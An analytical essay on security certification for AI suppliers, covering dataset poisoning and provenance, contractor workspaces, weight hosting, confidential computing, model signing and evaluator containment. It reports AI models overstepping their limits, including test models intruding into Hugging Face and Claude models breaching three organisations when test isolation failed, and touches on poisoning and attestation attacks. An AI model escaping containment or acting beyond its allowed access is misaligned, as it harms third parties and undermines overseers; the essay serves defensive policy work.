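An audit of a vendor's processes can establish that only authorised people edit a dataset and that a second expert reviews each example, but not that the dataset is clean. A poisoned example may come from an authorised person and look correct to the reviewer. A chemistry problem with an unusual phrase in its opening line and a slightly wrong answer might pass as an honest mistake. Similarly, the approved system produced and signed the malicious LiteLLM release of October.

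A provenance record makes such an attack easier to trace. For each example, the vendor would record who wrote, edited and reviewed it, when, and which version of the instructions they followed. The vendor would also store a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters it. The developer can recalculate the hash on delivery to check that it received what the reviewer approved.

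Hashes would have prevented a known weakness in datasets gathered from the internet. Some of these datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reported that some of the listed domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different content. The paper calculated that $60 would have been enough to replace 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Checking each download against a hash stored with its address would reveal the replacement, but would also reject harmless changes to a page.

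Provenance is harder to establish when a vendor buys existing material. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor has been looking for failed or acquired start-ups willing to sell their code, Slack messages, email, documents and recorded Zoom meetings. The people who wrote those messages didn't write them for training and may have mentioned customers' secrets. The vendor can record when it bought an archive and what it removed, but it may be unable to tell who altered a file before the sale. A developer should ask for proof that the seller had the right to sell the archive and screen the contents as it would public text.

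The developer can also have specialists read a random sample, though a sample can miss poisoned examples. If 250 documents in a million were poisoned, the specialists would have to read about 12,000 to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%. If 50 in a set of 10,000 expert-written examples were poisoned, they would have to read about 600. Sampling is therefore much more practical for the small, expensive datasets that vendors write to order than for large collections of public text. Both estimates assume that specialists recognise every poisoned example they read, but they may not recognise a well-disguised one, so the true chance of missing an attack is higher.

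Provenance records make sampling more effective. Suppose 100 contractors each wrote 100 of those 10,000 examples, and one contractor wrote all 50 poisoned ones. A random sample of 500 would miss them about 8% of the time, while checking five from each contractor would miss them about 3% of the time for the same amount of reading. More importantly, once the specialists find one bad example, they can use the record to identify whose other work to remove. Without it, they would have to re-examine the whole set. An attacker could spread the examples over many accounts, which is a good reason to verify contractors' identities.

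An assessor should also test whether the vendor's own review works. With the developer's agreement, the assessor could add harmless, marked errors to a batch, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before delivery. If the reviewers missed half of the errors, the vendor should not receive an integrity label, even if its records were excellent.

### Contractors who work from home

A TISAX label applies to locations, so it suits a factory but not a workforce spread over thousands of homes. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* reports that Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025. An assessor who visited Mercor's headquarters could inspect its central systems without seeing any of the laptops that the contractors use to read a developer's instructions.

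Checking a random sample of laptops would help, but it could miss many insecure ones. If an assessor inspects 300 laptops and finds no problems, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the laptops have one. If the vendor has 30,000 laptops, nearly 300 could still be insecure. An attacker needs only one, so the vendor has to limit what each laptop can reveal.

The most practical solution is probably to treat the online workspace as the audited site. Contractors would log in to a workspace that shows them one task at a time, blocks downloads, and sends each answer to the vendor's servers without leaving a copy on the laptop. The assessor could then test the workspace thoroughly and check a sample of the laptops only for malware that records screens or keystrokes. No software can stop a contractor from photographing the screen with a phone, so the vendor would still need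 to split sensitive projects between contractors.

Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human* criticises Mercor for not telling contractors whose AI they are training. Withholding the client's name has some security value, because contractors can't as easily sell secrets about a client they can't identify. But contractors may object to working for particular companies, and a vendor can name the client while keeping the training methods confidential.

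Screenshots taken to monitor contractors may reveal that someone has shared an account or copied the instructions elsewhere, but they can also capture private messages and the client's material. According to the lawsuits against Mercor, the breach exposed such screenshots, among other data. A vendor that collects them for security therefore has more confidential data to protect. It would be safer for the vendor to record activity only inside the workspace, delete the recordings after a few weeks unless they are needed for an investigation, and tell contractors exactly what it collects.

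Short-term work also makes it important to close accounts promptly. When Meta paused its projects, the contractors on them could no longer log hours. An assessor should check that a vendor whose client pauses a project also ends the contractors' access to the client's instructions and tools that day, including copies in chat channels.

### Small vendors and individual experts

Strict security requirements could exclude the people whose knowledge a developer most wants to buy. A retired surgeon who writes 40 questions a year won't hire a security consultant, and small specialist firms may refuse to pay for an audit. If these suppliers all leave, developers get a narrower range of expertise and the remaining vendors can charge more.

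Losing small vendors could also make security worse. Suppose ten small firms each hold one developer's project, and none can get certification. If all ten projects move to one large vendor, that vendor may have better defences, but a single break-in could expose all ten. Separate keys for each project reduce that risk but don't remove it, because the projects would still share administrators and software.

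Small firms and individuals could work without a label inside an environment that the developer or a labelled vendor controls. This seems better than lowering the standard for every small firm, since thieves may target firms of any size. Unlabelled suppliers would still have to prove their identity, use a security key and have their work sampled, but they wouldn't need a security department. A small firm that kept the developer's instructions on its own computers would need the label.

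Some work needs even less. A developer could send an individual expert a general request, such as "write ten difficult questions about heart surgery", that reveals nothing about its training methods. The expert could reply by ordinary email, and the developer would screen the questions for integrity before using them. Screening takes some of the developer's staff time, but this is fairer than making the expert pay for an audit.

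### A specimen condition for a data vendor

The following wording is illustrative. No scheme issues the label it requires, and its levels and deadlines are proposals. "Protected Material" means the Buyer's instructions and grading rules, and all examples, ratings and practice environments that the Supplier makes for the Buyer.

> 1. Before receiving Protected Material, the Supplier must hold a valid AI supplier label for confidentiality at ISL3 and for integrity at the "very high" protection need.
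> 2. The label's scope must include every system and subcontractor that handles Protected Material, including messaging, support tickets, recordings, backups and contributors' online workspaces.
> 3. The Supplier must keep Protected Material under accounts and encryption keys that it uses for no other client. It may not use the Buyer's instructions or grading rules for anyone else.
> 4. Contributors may open Protected Material only in a workspace that the label covers or that the Buyer provides. Individuals and small firms that work only in such a workspace need no label of their own.
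> 5. The Supplier must fix the exact version of all outside software on systems in scope and wait seven days before installing a new version. A named security officer may approve an urgent fix sooner but must record the reason.
> 6. For each example, the Supplier must record who wrote, edited and reviewed it, the dates, the version of the instructions, and a cryptographic hash. It may replace names with codes if it can identify the person during an investigation.
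> 7. The Buyer may examine any sample of the work and, through the assessor, add marked errors to test the Supplier's review. The Supplier must withdraw a contributor's work on request while either party investigates it.
> 8. The Supplier must notify the Buyer within 24 hours of learning that an intruder or malicious software may have reached a system in scope. Within 72 hours, it must list the Protected Material and the Buyer's logins that may be affected.
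> 9. The Supplier must report a lapse or suspension of its label within two days and give 30 days' notice of a change in its ownership, or as much notice as the law allows.
> 10. After any notice under clauses 8 or 9, the Buyer may stop sending Protected Material and withdraw access. It may terminate the contract if the Supplier concealed an incident or made a false statement about its label, but not solely because the Supplier reported an incident on time.

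## Where suppliers and hosts of model weights differ

A developer has to put its model weights somewhere before anyone can use the model, whether on its own computers, in a rented data centre, on a customer's machines or on a public website. The location affects who needs security certification and who has a reason to demand it, and sometimes the developer has to demand it from its own customer.

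### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who has a reason to demand a label | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface only | The developer or its host | The customer, from the developer | Integrity and availability of the service |
| Hosting by a cloud company | The cloud company, on its own machines | The developer, from the cloud company | Confidentiality, then integrity |
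| Installation on a customer's own or a classified system | The customer or its contractor | The developer, from the customer; the customer, from the developer | Confidentiality for the developer; integrity for the customer |
| Open publication | Anyone who downloads them | Users, from the publisher or distributor | Integrity |
| Access for outside evaluators and contractors | Usually the developer, sometimes the outsider | The developer, from the outsider | Confidentiality, and containment of the model during tests |

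Containment means keeping a model from acting on systems outside the test.

If a bank pays for a copy of a model to run in its own data centre, a failure of the bank's security could expose the developer's weights. The developer therefore has a stronger reason than the bank to ask for proof of security, although in most industries the buyer is the one who requires certification. The bank may also want proof that nobody altered the model before delivery, so one contract could require a confidentiality certification from the bank and an integrity certification from the developer.

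### Access through an interface

Most customers use a model only through the developer's API, so a break-in at the customer may expose its account but not the weights. The customer can't inspect the model or directly check whether the API is serving the one the developer tested. An integrity label for the developer would help, but few customers can insist on one.

Offering a model only through an interface doesn't fully protect it from copying. RAND's study of weight security covers mimicry, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate it. Certifying the data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the copier can use an ordinary account. The developer has to check its customers and watch for suspicious patterns of requests.

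Customer checks can be uneven when other companies resell the model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing, reports that the company's customer verification varies by access channel. A developer could require a cloud company that resells its model to check customers as carefully as the developer does.

### Weights in a cloud company's data centre

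A developer that rents computers is the host's customer, so it can demand a label like any other buyer. But it may not be able to leave easily if the host later loses the label. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a label were valid for three years, the host would have to renew it at least three times during that contract.

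Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the maker of the rival model Grok, over terms that run into 2029. It expects the fees to reach about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day. If a developer still owed fees at that rate while the host's label was suspended, moving the weights out for two weeks would cost it about $1.4 billion in unused capacity, which would be a strong incentive to leave them there. A security condition for a host therefore needs to stop the fees for any capacity that the developer can't safely use.

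Hosts may also compete with the suppliers whose weights they hold. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and warns investors that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. The host's label should cover the separation between staff who run the data centre and staff who build the host's own models, including access to usage statistics, which could reveal how a rival's product is selling.

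The host's employees can be a security risk even if the host is trustworthy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns of people seeking jobs under false identities to reach its proprietary information, and of outsiders putting pressure on its employees. Someone could use either approach against the host. The developer can vet its own staff, but for the host's staff it has to rely on the contract, the assessor and the hardware's protections.

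### What confidential computing can protect

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and when sending them over a network. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights in its memory to run the model, and an administrator who controls the computer may be able to read them there. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this. The processor creates a protected area that the host's administrators and operating system can't read, and encrypts data from that area before it goes to ordinary memory. This protection can extend to recent AI chips that run the model, although some of them restrict access to their own memory instead of encrypting it.

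The developer can use this hardware to keep control of the decryption key:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the host and keeps the key on its own server.
2. The host starts the protected area. The hardware calculates a hash of the software loaded there and signs a report with a key that the chip maker built in.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved software. This check is called remote attestation.
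4. If both match, the server sends the key to the protected area over an encrypted connection, and the weights are decrypted only inside it.

Under this arrangement, an administrator who copies the stored file gets only encrypted data. If the host changes the software to export the weights, its hash changes and the developer's server does not send the key. The developer can also withhold the key from a machine that has been moved to an unapproved building, if it can reliably check the machine's location.

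The greatest weakness is physical access. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key may be able to make an unprotected machine pass remote attestation. The attack requires handling the server, which the host's own technicians can do but most online criminals can't. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop such physical attacks, so the host still needs locked cages, cameras and two-person rules.

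Attestation proves which program is running, but even an approved program may have a flaw that lets an intruder read the weights from inside the protected area. Attestation also does not stop someone from using the model's answers to mimic it, because those answers have to leave the protected area. It does not ensure availability either, since the host can still switch off the power.

Training is harder to protect than running a finished model. It can involve many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and researchers often change the software, so the developer has to keep approving new versions. A developer might therefore require confidential computing for finished models and accept other controls for training until the hardware improves.

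Confidential computing could narrow an audit but wouldn't replace it. An assessor could load a harmless, unapproved version of the software and confirm that the developer's server withholds the key. The assessor would then inspect the building and the records of who had opened the servers. If the host also ran the key server, the test would prove little, because the host's administrator might be able to approve the software and release the key.

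### Weights on a customer's system

Some customers want the model on their own machines because they can't send their data outside. Each installation would give thieves another place to attack, so the developer's weights would be only as safe as the least secure customer kept them. If each of *n* sites has an independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical 1% chance at each of 20 sites, it is about 18%.

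RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked its model. To prevent that leak, Mistral would have had to demand security from the customer, although a certification label might not have stopped an employee who already had permission to use the files.

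Many customers would resist being assessed. A bank, for example, already answers to financial regulators and may see no reason to let another assessor into its data centre. The developer can offer a smaller model whose theft would do less harm, or supply a sealed machine that the customer can use but not open. It could also accept the bank's existing audits for general controls and have the assessor check only the machines that hold the weights. The developer must also be able to refuse the sale, because the customer's payment may be tiny compared with the value of the weights.

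The developer has even less power when its weights are on a classified government system. Governments approve their own classified systems and won't let commercial assessors without security clearances inspect them. The developer may not learn which building its weights are in. It can reasonably accept the government's approval in place of a label, since such systems are often built to withstand foreign intelligence services. But it should still ask whether the approval covers theft by authorised users and who will tell it about a leak.

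If a contractor runs the system, the government can demand security on behalf of both itself and the developer. Section 1513, the US defence provision on AI security, covers companies that store or host AI for the defence department. The developer should still have a direct contractual right to be told about a break-in, because the department could treat the incident as secret and the same weights may be in use elsewhere.

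The government needs to know that it has received the model it tested. Engineers may carry updates into an isolated network on physical media, and someone could substitute a file on the way. A signature on the weights lets the government check them without trusting everyone who handled the media.

### Open weights and what a signature proves

Openly published weights still need protection against tampering. Many users get their copies from Hugging Face, a hub where developers publish models and datasets.

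In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean. OpenAI then disclosed that models it was testing had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) said the unreleased model involved was a research prototype, which it had deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible to researchers.

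Hugging Face's findings are reassuring about the packages and public models it checked. But Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove the intruder couldn't have changed one. Users shouldn't have to rely entirely on the hub's investigation, and signatures let them check for themselves.

To sign a model, the developer lists a hash of every file in a document called a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. A user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the weights, the check fails. An unsigned list of hashes on the same hub would give much weaker protection, because an intruder who replaced a file could replace the list too.

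The user also has to know that the public key belongs to the developer. The developer could publish the key on its own website, or use a service that ties each signature to a verified identity and records it in a public log, which the developer can watch for signatures it didn't make. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025 that supports both approaches.

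| What a user may want to know | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the files since the developer signed them? | No, if the developer's key is safe |
| Did the named developer sign them? | Yes, if the user has verified the public key or identity |
| Is this the newest version? | Nothing; someone may offer an old version with a known flaw |
| Is the model free of backdoors? | Nothing; the developer may have signed a model trained on poisoned data |
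| Has anyone stolen a copy? | Nothing |

Users often download models that someone has compressed to run on cheaper computers. Compression changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches, even if whoever compressed the model did nothing wrong. That person would need to sign the new files and record which original they came from and how they converted it. If the conversion always gives the same output, a user could repeat it to check the result.

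An integrity label could therefore require a distributor to verify signatures on upload, show users any failure, and record which original each converted version came from. An assessor could upload a harmless altered file and check whether the distributor caught it. People who download models for free have little power to demand such a label, but large companies that pay the distributor for support or private storage have more. If those companies demanded the label, everyone else would benefit too.

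### Evaluators and other contractors

Some outside evaluations require the weights, or access with the normal safeguards switched off. A developer can require the evaluator to hold a security label before granting such access. An independent scheme should set the required level, and the developer should have to accept any evaluator that meets it, so that the developer can't use the requirement to exclude an unwelcome critic.

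Even an evaluator that never holds the weights can put other people at risk. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration involving the evaluation firm Irregular had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the activity until Anthropic contacted them.

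By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). The incidents were rare relative to the number of transcripts, but a supplier that builds many tests can repeat one mistake across them.

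Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive co-authored RAND's study of weight security. Such expertise doesn't guarantee that every test environment has the right settings. A confidentiality label wouldn't have addressed this failure either, because the harm came from what the models did, not from stolen weights. Evaluators that run dangerous tests also need to meet a containment requirement.

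According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic migliora la sicurezza dell'ambiente di test*, Anthropic advises partners that test models without cyber safeguards to use environments with no internet access and to look for misconfigurations before starting. It also advises them to confirm that every task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task may look for a way around it. Anthropic further recommends stating which actions are allowed and monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time.

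An assessor could test the isolation directly by running a harmless program that tries to contact an outside server. The settings may change between evaluations, so the evaluator should repeat the check each time and send the result to the developer. The developer should also check its own side. Anthropic took this view when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

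Evaluators could also work inside the developer's organisation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the prospectus as keeping Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Such evaluators would need vetting and confidentiality rules but no secure data centre of their own. But the developer would control the equipment and could see what they were looking for, so the arrangement should guarantee them private notes and the right to publish their conclusions.

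Contractors with ordinary logins can create a similar risk. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its cyber abilities. According to the report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it was investigating. It had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. Anthropic did not confirm the access in these statements, and nobody claimed that the group had taken the weights.

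The Next Web interpreted the case as a gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's. If the report is accurate, any certification of the vendor should have covered its user accounts as well as its storage. Each login should belong to a named person, work only on an approved device and expire when the job ends.

Most other suppliers shouldn't need certification for handling model weights. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed an intruder had used outside business software to reach some of its sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said the intruder didn't access model weights, source code or users' messages. If so, the separation between its office systems and its models held. An assessor should test that separation at the developer, which is cheaper than certifying every company that sells it office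 software.

### Harm outside the contract

The main economic objection to a contract label is that much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the contract. A thief could, for example, remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks on hospitals. The developer and its host would bear only part of the loss, so they may agree on less security than the public needs.

Suppose a set of security measures costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by *d*. If a theft would cost the developer *B* and everyone else *E*, the measures are worth it to the developer when *d* × *B* > *C*, and to society when *d* × (*B* + *E*) > *C*. With invented figures of $300 million for *C*, 2 percentage points for *d*, $5 billion for *B* and $50 billion for *E*, the measures prevent expected losses of only $100 million a year for the developer, but $1.1 billion for society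 as a whole.

Mitch and colleagues found the same problem in other industries. The US government regulated security at chemical plants partly because more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of one, and a plant's owner has too little reason to pay for protecting them all. Stolen weights could cause harm much further away and would be cheap to use. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

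The objection is weaker if a theft would also badly damage the developer. CBS News reports that investors are expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. If a theft lowered that value by 2%, the owners would lose $20 billion, and the measures in the example would be worth $400 million a year to them. But a developer loses no reputation from a theft that nobody discovers, and a host may lose much less than the developer. So contracts alone would probably produce too little security against patient, secretive attackers such as foreign intelligence services.

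Governments can partly correct this as buyers, because they have to deal with attacks on their citizens as well as the loss of a product. A government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer and every host of its weights held a specified security label. This would protect the public most if the condition covered every copy of the model, since a thief could otherwise take a copy that the government didn't use. A new administration may drop the condition.

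Insurers could push in the same direction if they had to pay for the consequences of a theft. They could charge less to hosts with a label or refuse to cover hosts without one. But liability insurance normally pays only when the client is legally responsible, and only up to a limit. A hospital that was attacked would have to prove that the attacker used the stolen model and that the host was at fault. An insurer with a $500 million limit has no financial reason to prevent harm above that amount.

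Insurance is also weakest against the most capable attackers. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging state-backed attacks. Insurers also have little data for estimating how likely a weight theft is or how much it would cost. They seem more likely to help with criminals and careless employees, roughly the threats SL3 addresses, than with the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

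The most direct remedy is a legal minimum that applies whatever the contract says. The US electricity industry first wrote its own voluntary standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Its standards body then asked Congress for help, and a 2005 law gave that body the power to penalise violations. According to Mitch and colleagues, the industry drafts the standards and the federal government approves and enforces them. An AI label could develop the same way, with buyers testing the requirements before a legislature made some of them compulsory.

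The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law sets a numbered security level. A regulator could use a label to define "adequate" more precisely, and a developer with a legal duty would have a stronger reason to require the label from its hosts.

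A legal minimum must also be renewed and updated. Congress let the authority for the chemical plant rules expire in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. Before that, according to a review that Mitch and colleagues cite, the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than ten years. Contracts can change faster than laws, so the law could set the minimum while developers demand more in their contracts for their newest models.

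### A specimen condition for a host

This wording, like the condition for a data vendor, is only an illustration, and the label it requires doesn't exist. "Protected Weights" means the Developer's closed model weights, including checkpoints, backups and converted copies.

> 1. Before receiving Protected Weights, the Host must hold a valid AI supplier label for confidentiality at SL3 and for integrity at the "very high" protection need. The Developer may require SL4 for a more capable model on 12 months' notice and may withhold that model until the Host reaches SL4.
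> 2. The label's scope must include every site, cluster, backup and administrative system that could give someone access to Protected Weights, and every subcontractor with such access.
> 3. The Developer alone controls the decryption keys. For finished models, its key server releases a key only to hardware that passes remote attestation with approved software. For training, the parties must agree on other controls in writing.
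> 4. The Host must limit outgoing data from the systems that hold Protected Weights. No single person may export or alter them, change that limit, or open a server that holds them.
> 5. The Host must verify the Developer's signature each time it loads Protected Weights and must report any failure at once.
> 6. Employees who develop the Host's own AI models may not have access to Protected Weights, the Developer's customer data or its usage statistics.
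> 7. If the Host sells access to the Developer's model, it must check customers to the Developer's standard and give the Developer enough information to investigate misuse.
> 8. Once a year and after any major change, an assessor may try to remove a dummy file similar in size to the Protected Weights. If the assessor succeeds, the Host may receive no new Protected Weights until it has fixed the weakness and passed another test.
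> 9. The Host must notify the Developer within 24 hours of learning of a possible intrusion into a system in scope. At any time, it must be able to take a named model out of use within one hour of the Developer's request.
> 10. If the label lapses or is suspended, the Developer may withdraw Protected Weights and owes no fees for capacity it can't use as a result. The Host loses no other payment solely because it reported an incident on time.
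> 11. The Host must carry insurance for harm to third parties up to an agreed amount. Either party may report a suspected theft of Protected Weights to the responsible government agency without the other's consent.
> 12. When the contract ends, the Host must delete all Protected Weights and the Developer must destroy the keys to any encrypted copies left with the Host. An assessor must check the Host's systems for unencrypted copies within 30 days.

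## Whether certification improves security, and what it costs

RAND's review of US security regimes could not establish which approach protects best because, as Mitch and colleagues explain, there is too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are. Studies of online shops, website seals and British companies offer some guidance for AI suppliers, but their results have two possible explanations that are easy to confuse.

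If certified data vendors suffer half as many break-ins as uncertified ones, certification may have made them more secure (an effect), or the vendors that applied may have been more secure already (selection). In either case, the label helps a developer choose the safer of two vendors. But a developer that requires all its vendors to get certified gains only if certification improves their security or the audit excludes those that can't pass.

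### Scanners that missed known flaws

Online shops that take card payments must show their banks that they meet the payment-card security standard. Most do this with a questionnaire and a quarterly remote scan by an outside company. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six of these scanning services. They built a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered a scan, repaired only what the scanner required, and repeated this until the shop passed.

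| Scanner | Approved by the card industry's council | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (shared technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Under the industry's rules, 26 of the 29 flaws should have prevented the shop from passing. None of the scanners detected that the shop sent login details without encryption. All of them detected that its database was open to the internet, but only two required a repair. The most expensive scanner left more flaws in place than the one that cost $250.

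This experiment avoids the selection problem because the same shop went through every scan. It also shows a small effect, since the shop had fewer flaws after each certification than before. But a bank would have seen a pass each time, whether 7 or 25 flaws remained.

Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is weaker evidence against certification, partly because the researchers couldn't confirm their assumption that most of the sites had passed a scan. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, was a missing check on code loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker can't exploit without further work. None of the sites had the default database password that the researchers had planted in their own shop.

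The study didn't cover on-site audits, which the card industry requires mainly of large merchants. An assessor who visits a weights host could find problems that no remote scanner would detect. But on-site audits also depend on the assessor's skill. The approved scanners had all passed a test on a system with planted flaws before they could sell their services, so the scanner results suggest that approving a firm once isn't enough.

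The card industry's council told the researchers that it keeps changing its tests so that scanners can't be tuned to pass them. It also warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers, though a shop has little reason to complain about a scanner that passed it too easily. An AI scheme should therefore test its assessors repeatedly on systems they haven't seen, and require them to report what they find and to fail the supplier when the rules call for it.

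The study also suggests that automatic monitoring can only partly replace auditors. The card industry's most thorough self-assessment for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them. Most of the others concern company policies or what the merchant's software can do.

### When the wrong companies seek the label

A label can mislead buyers if the companies most eager to get it are those that most need to look trustworthy, a problem economists call adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for it among website seals, the small badges sites display to assure visitors that they handle data responsibly. He compared about half a million popular sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for junk email, unwanted software and similar problems.

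Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at more complex sites. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own assessments and had revoked only two seals in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 but had not required any site to change its practices in response.

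BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, had stricter entry checks, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. This suggests that strict checks can prevent adverse selection. However, about seven of the sites would have been untrustworthy at the rate for uncertified sites, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because if the worst sites were the most likely to apply, certification could have improved every one of them and still left the group below average. Edelman measured all the sites at one point in time, so his study can't show whether the seal improved them.

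Edelman's measure also differed from what the TRUSTe seal certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but SiteAdvisor would lower its rating. Edelman also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Both are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures, though visitors probably did take the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

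The underlying condition is simple. A label should raise a buyer's confidence only if secure suppliers are more likely to hold it than insecure ones:

P(label | secure) > P(label | insecure)

As an invented example, suppose 80% of data vendors are secure, and 90% of those hold a label. If 60% of the insecure vendors also hold it, the chance that a labelled vendor is secure is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.12), or about 86%. If insecure vendors are so keen to reassure customers that 95% of them get it, the chance falls to 79%, slightly below the 80% for a vendor picked at random.

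This danger would be greatest while certification was voluntary, because a vendor that had just suffered a breach might be among the first to apply. Requiring certification by contract reduces the danger because every vendor has to apply, whether or not it has something to hide, but auditors still have to fail the insecure ones.

### Britain's Cyber Essentials

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to a label that buyers require. Since 2014 it has certified organisations for five basic defences: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. The standard certificate relies on a self-assessment that an outside body reviews, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year, and suppliers need one for some central government contracts.

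The most thorough evaluation is the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, and interviewed 33 of the holders. Among holders, 82% were confident that the scheme's defences protected them against common attacks, and 85% said it had improved their understanding of the risks.

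These are opinions, and they are hard to interpret because the comparison group, organisations that had never been certified, was about as confident in its security as the certified organisations were. The evaluators thought overconfidence was likely. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the same defences without the scheme, which suggests that certification attracted organisations already inclined to improve their security. But some holders said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about, which would be a real effect.

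The survey didn't compare numbers of successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and victims may not report them. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Process Evaluation*, an earlier study of how the scheme was running, also noted that a certified organisation may become better at noticing attacks, so it can record more of them even as its security improves.

DSIT also cites a 2015 study in which the five defences dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested. This is good evidence that the defences work, but it doesn't show that certified organisations use them consistently or would have lacked them without certification.

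### Fewer insurance claims

The strongest figures in favour of the scheme come from insurers. DSIT reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. By October 2024 the UK government was citing a figure of 92%, and the minister in charge said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits. A later government press release repeated the figure and described it as "proving it works".

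The insurance data don't prove that certification improves security. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they come from the provider of the free insurance that organisations receive with their certificate. Organisations that buy cyber insurance may do so because they expect trouble, while those that get it free didn't choose it, and some may forget they have it.

Selection alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose careful organisations make one claim a year per hundred policies and careless ones make ten. If 95% of certified organisations are careful but only 30% of the others are, the certified group makes 1.45 claims per hundred policies and the others make 7.3. The certified group makes 80% fewer claims, even though certification has no effect in this example.

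The example works only if the two groups differ greatly, so it seems more likely that certification also has some effect. But there is good reason to expect the groups to differ, because certified organisations are a small minority that could easily be unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024.

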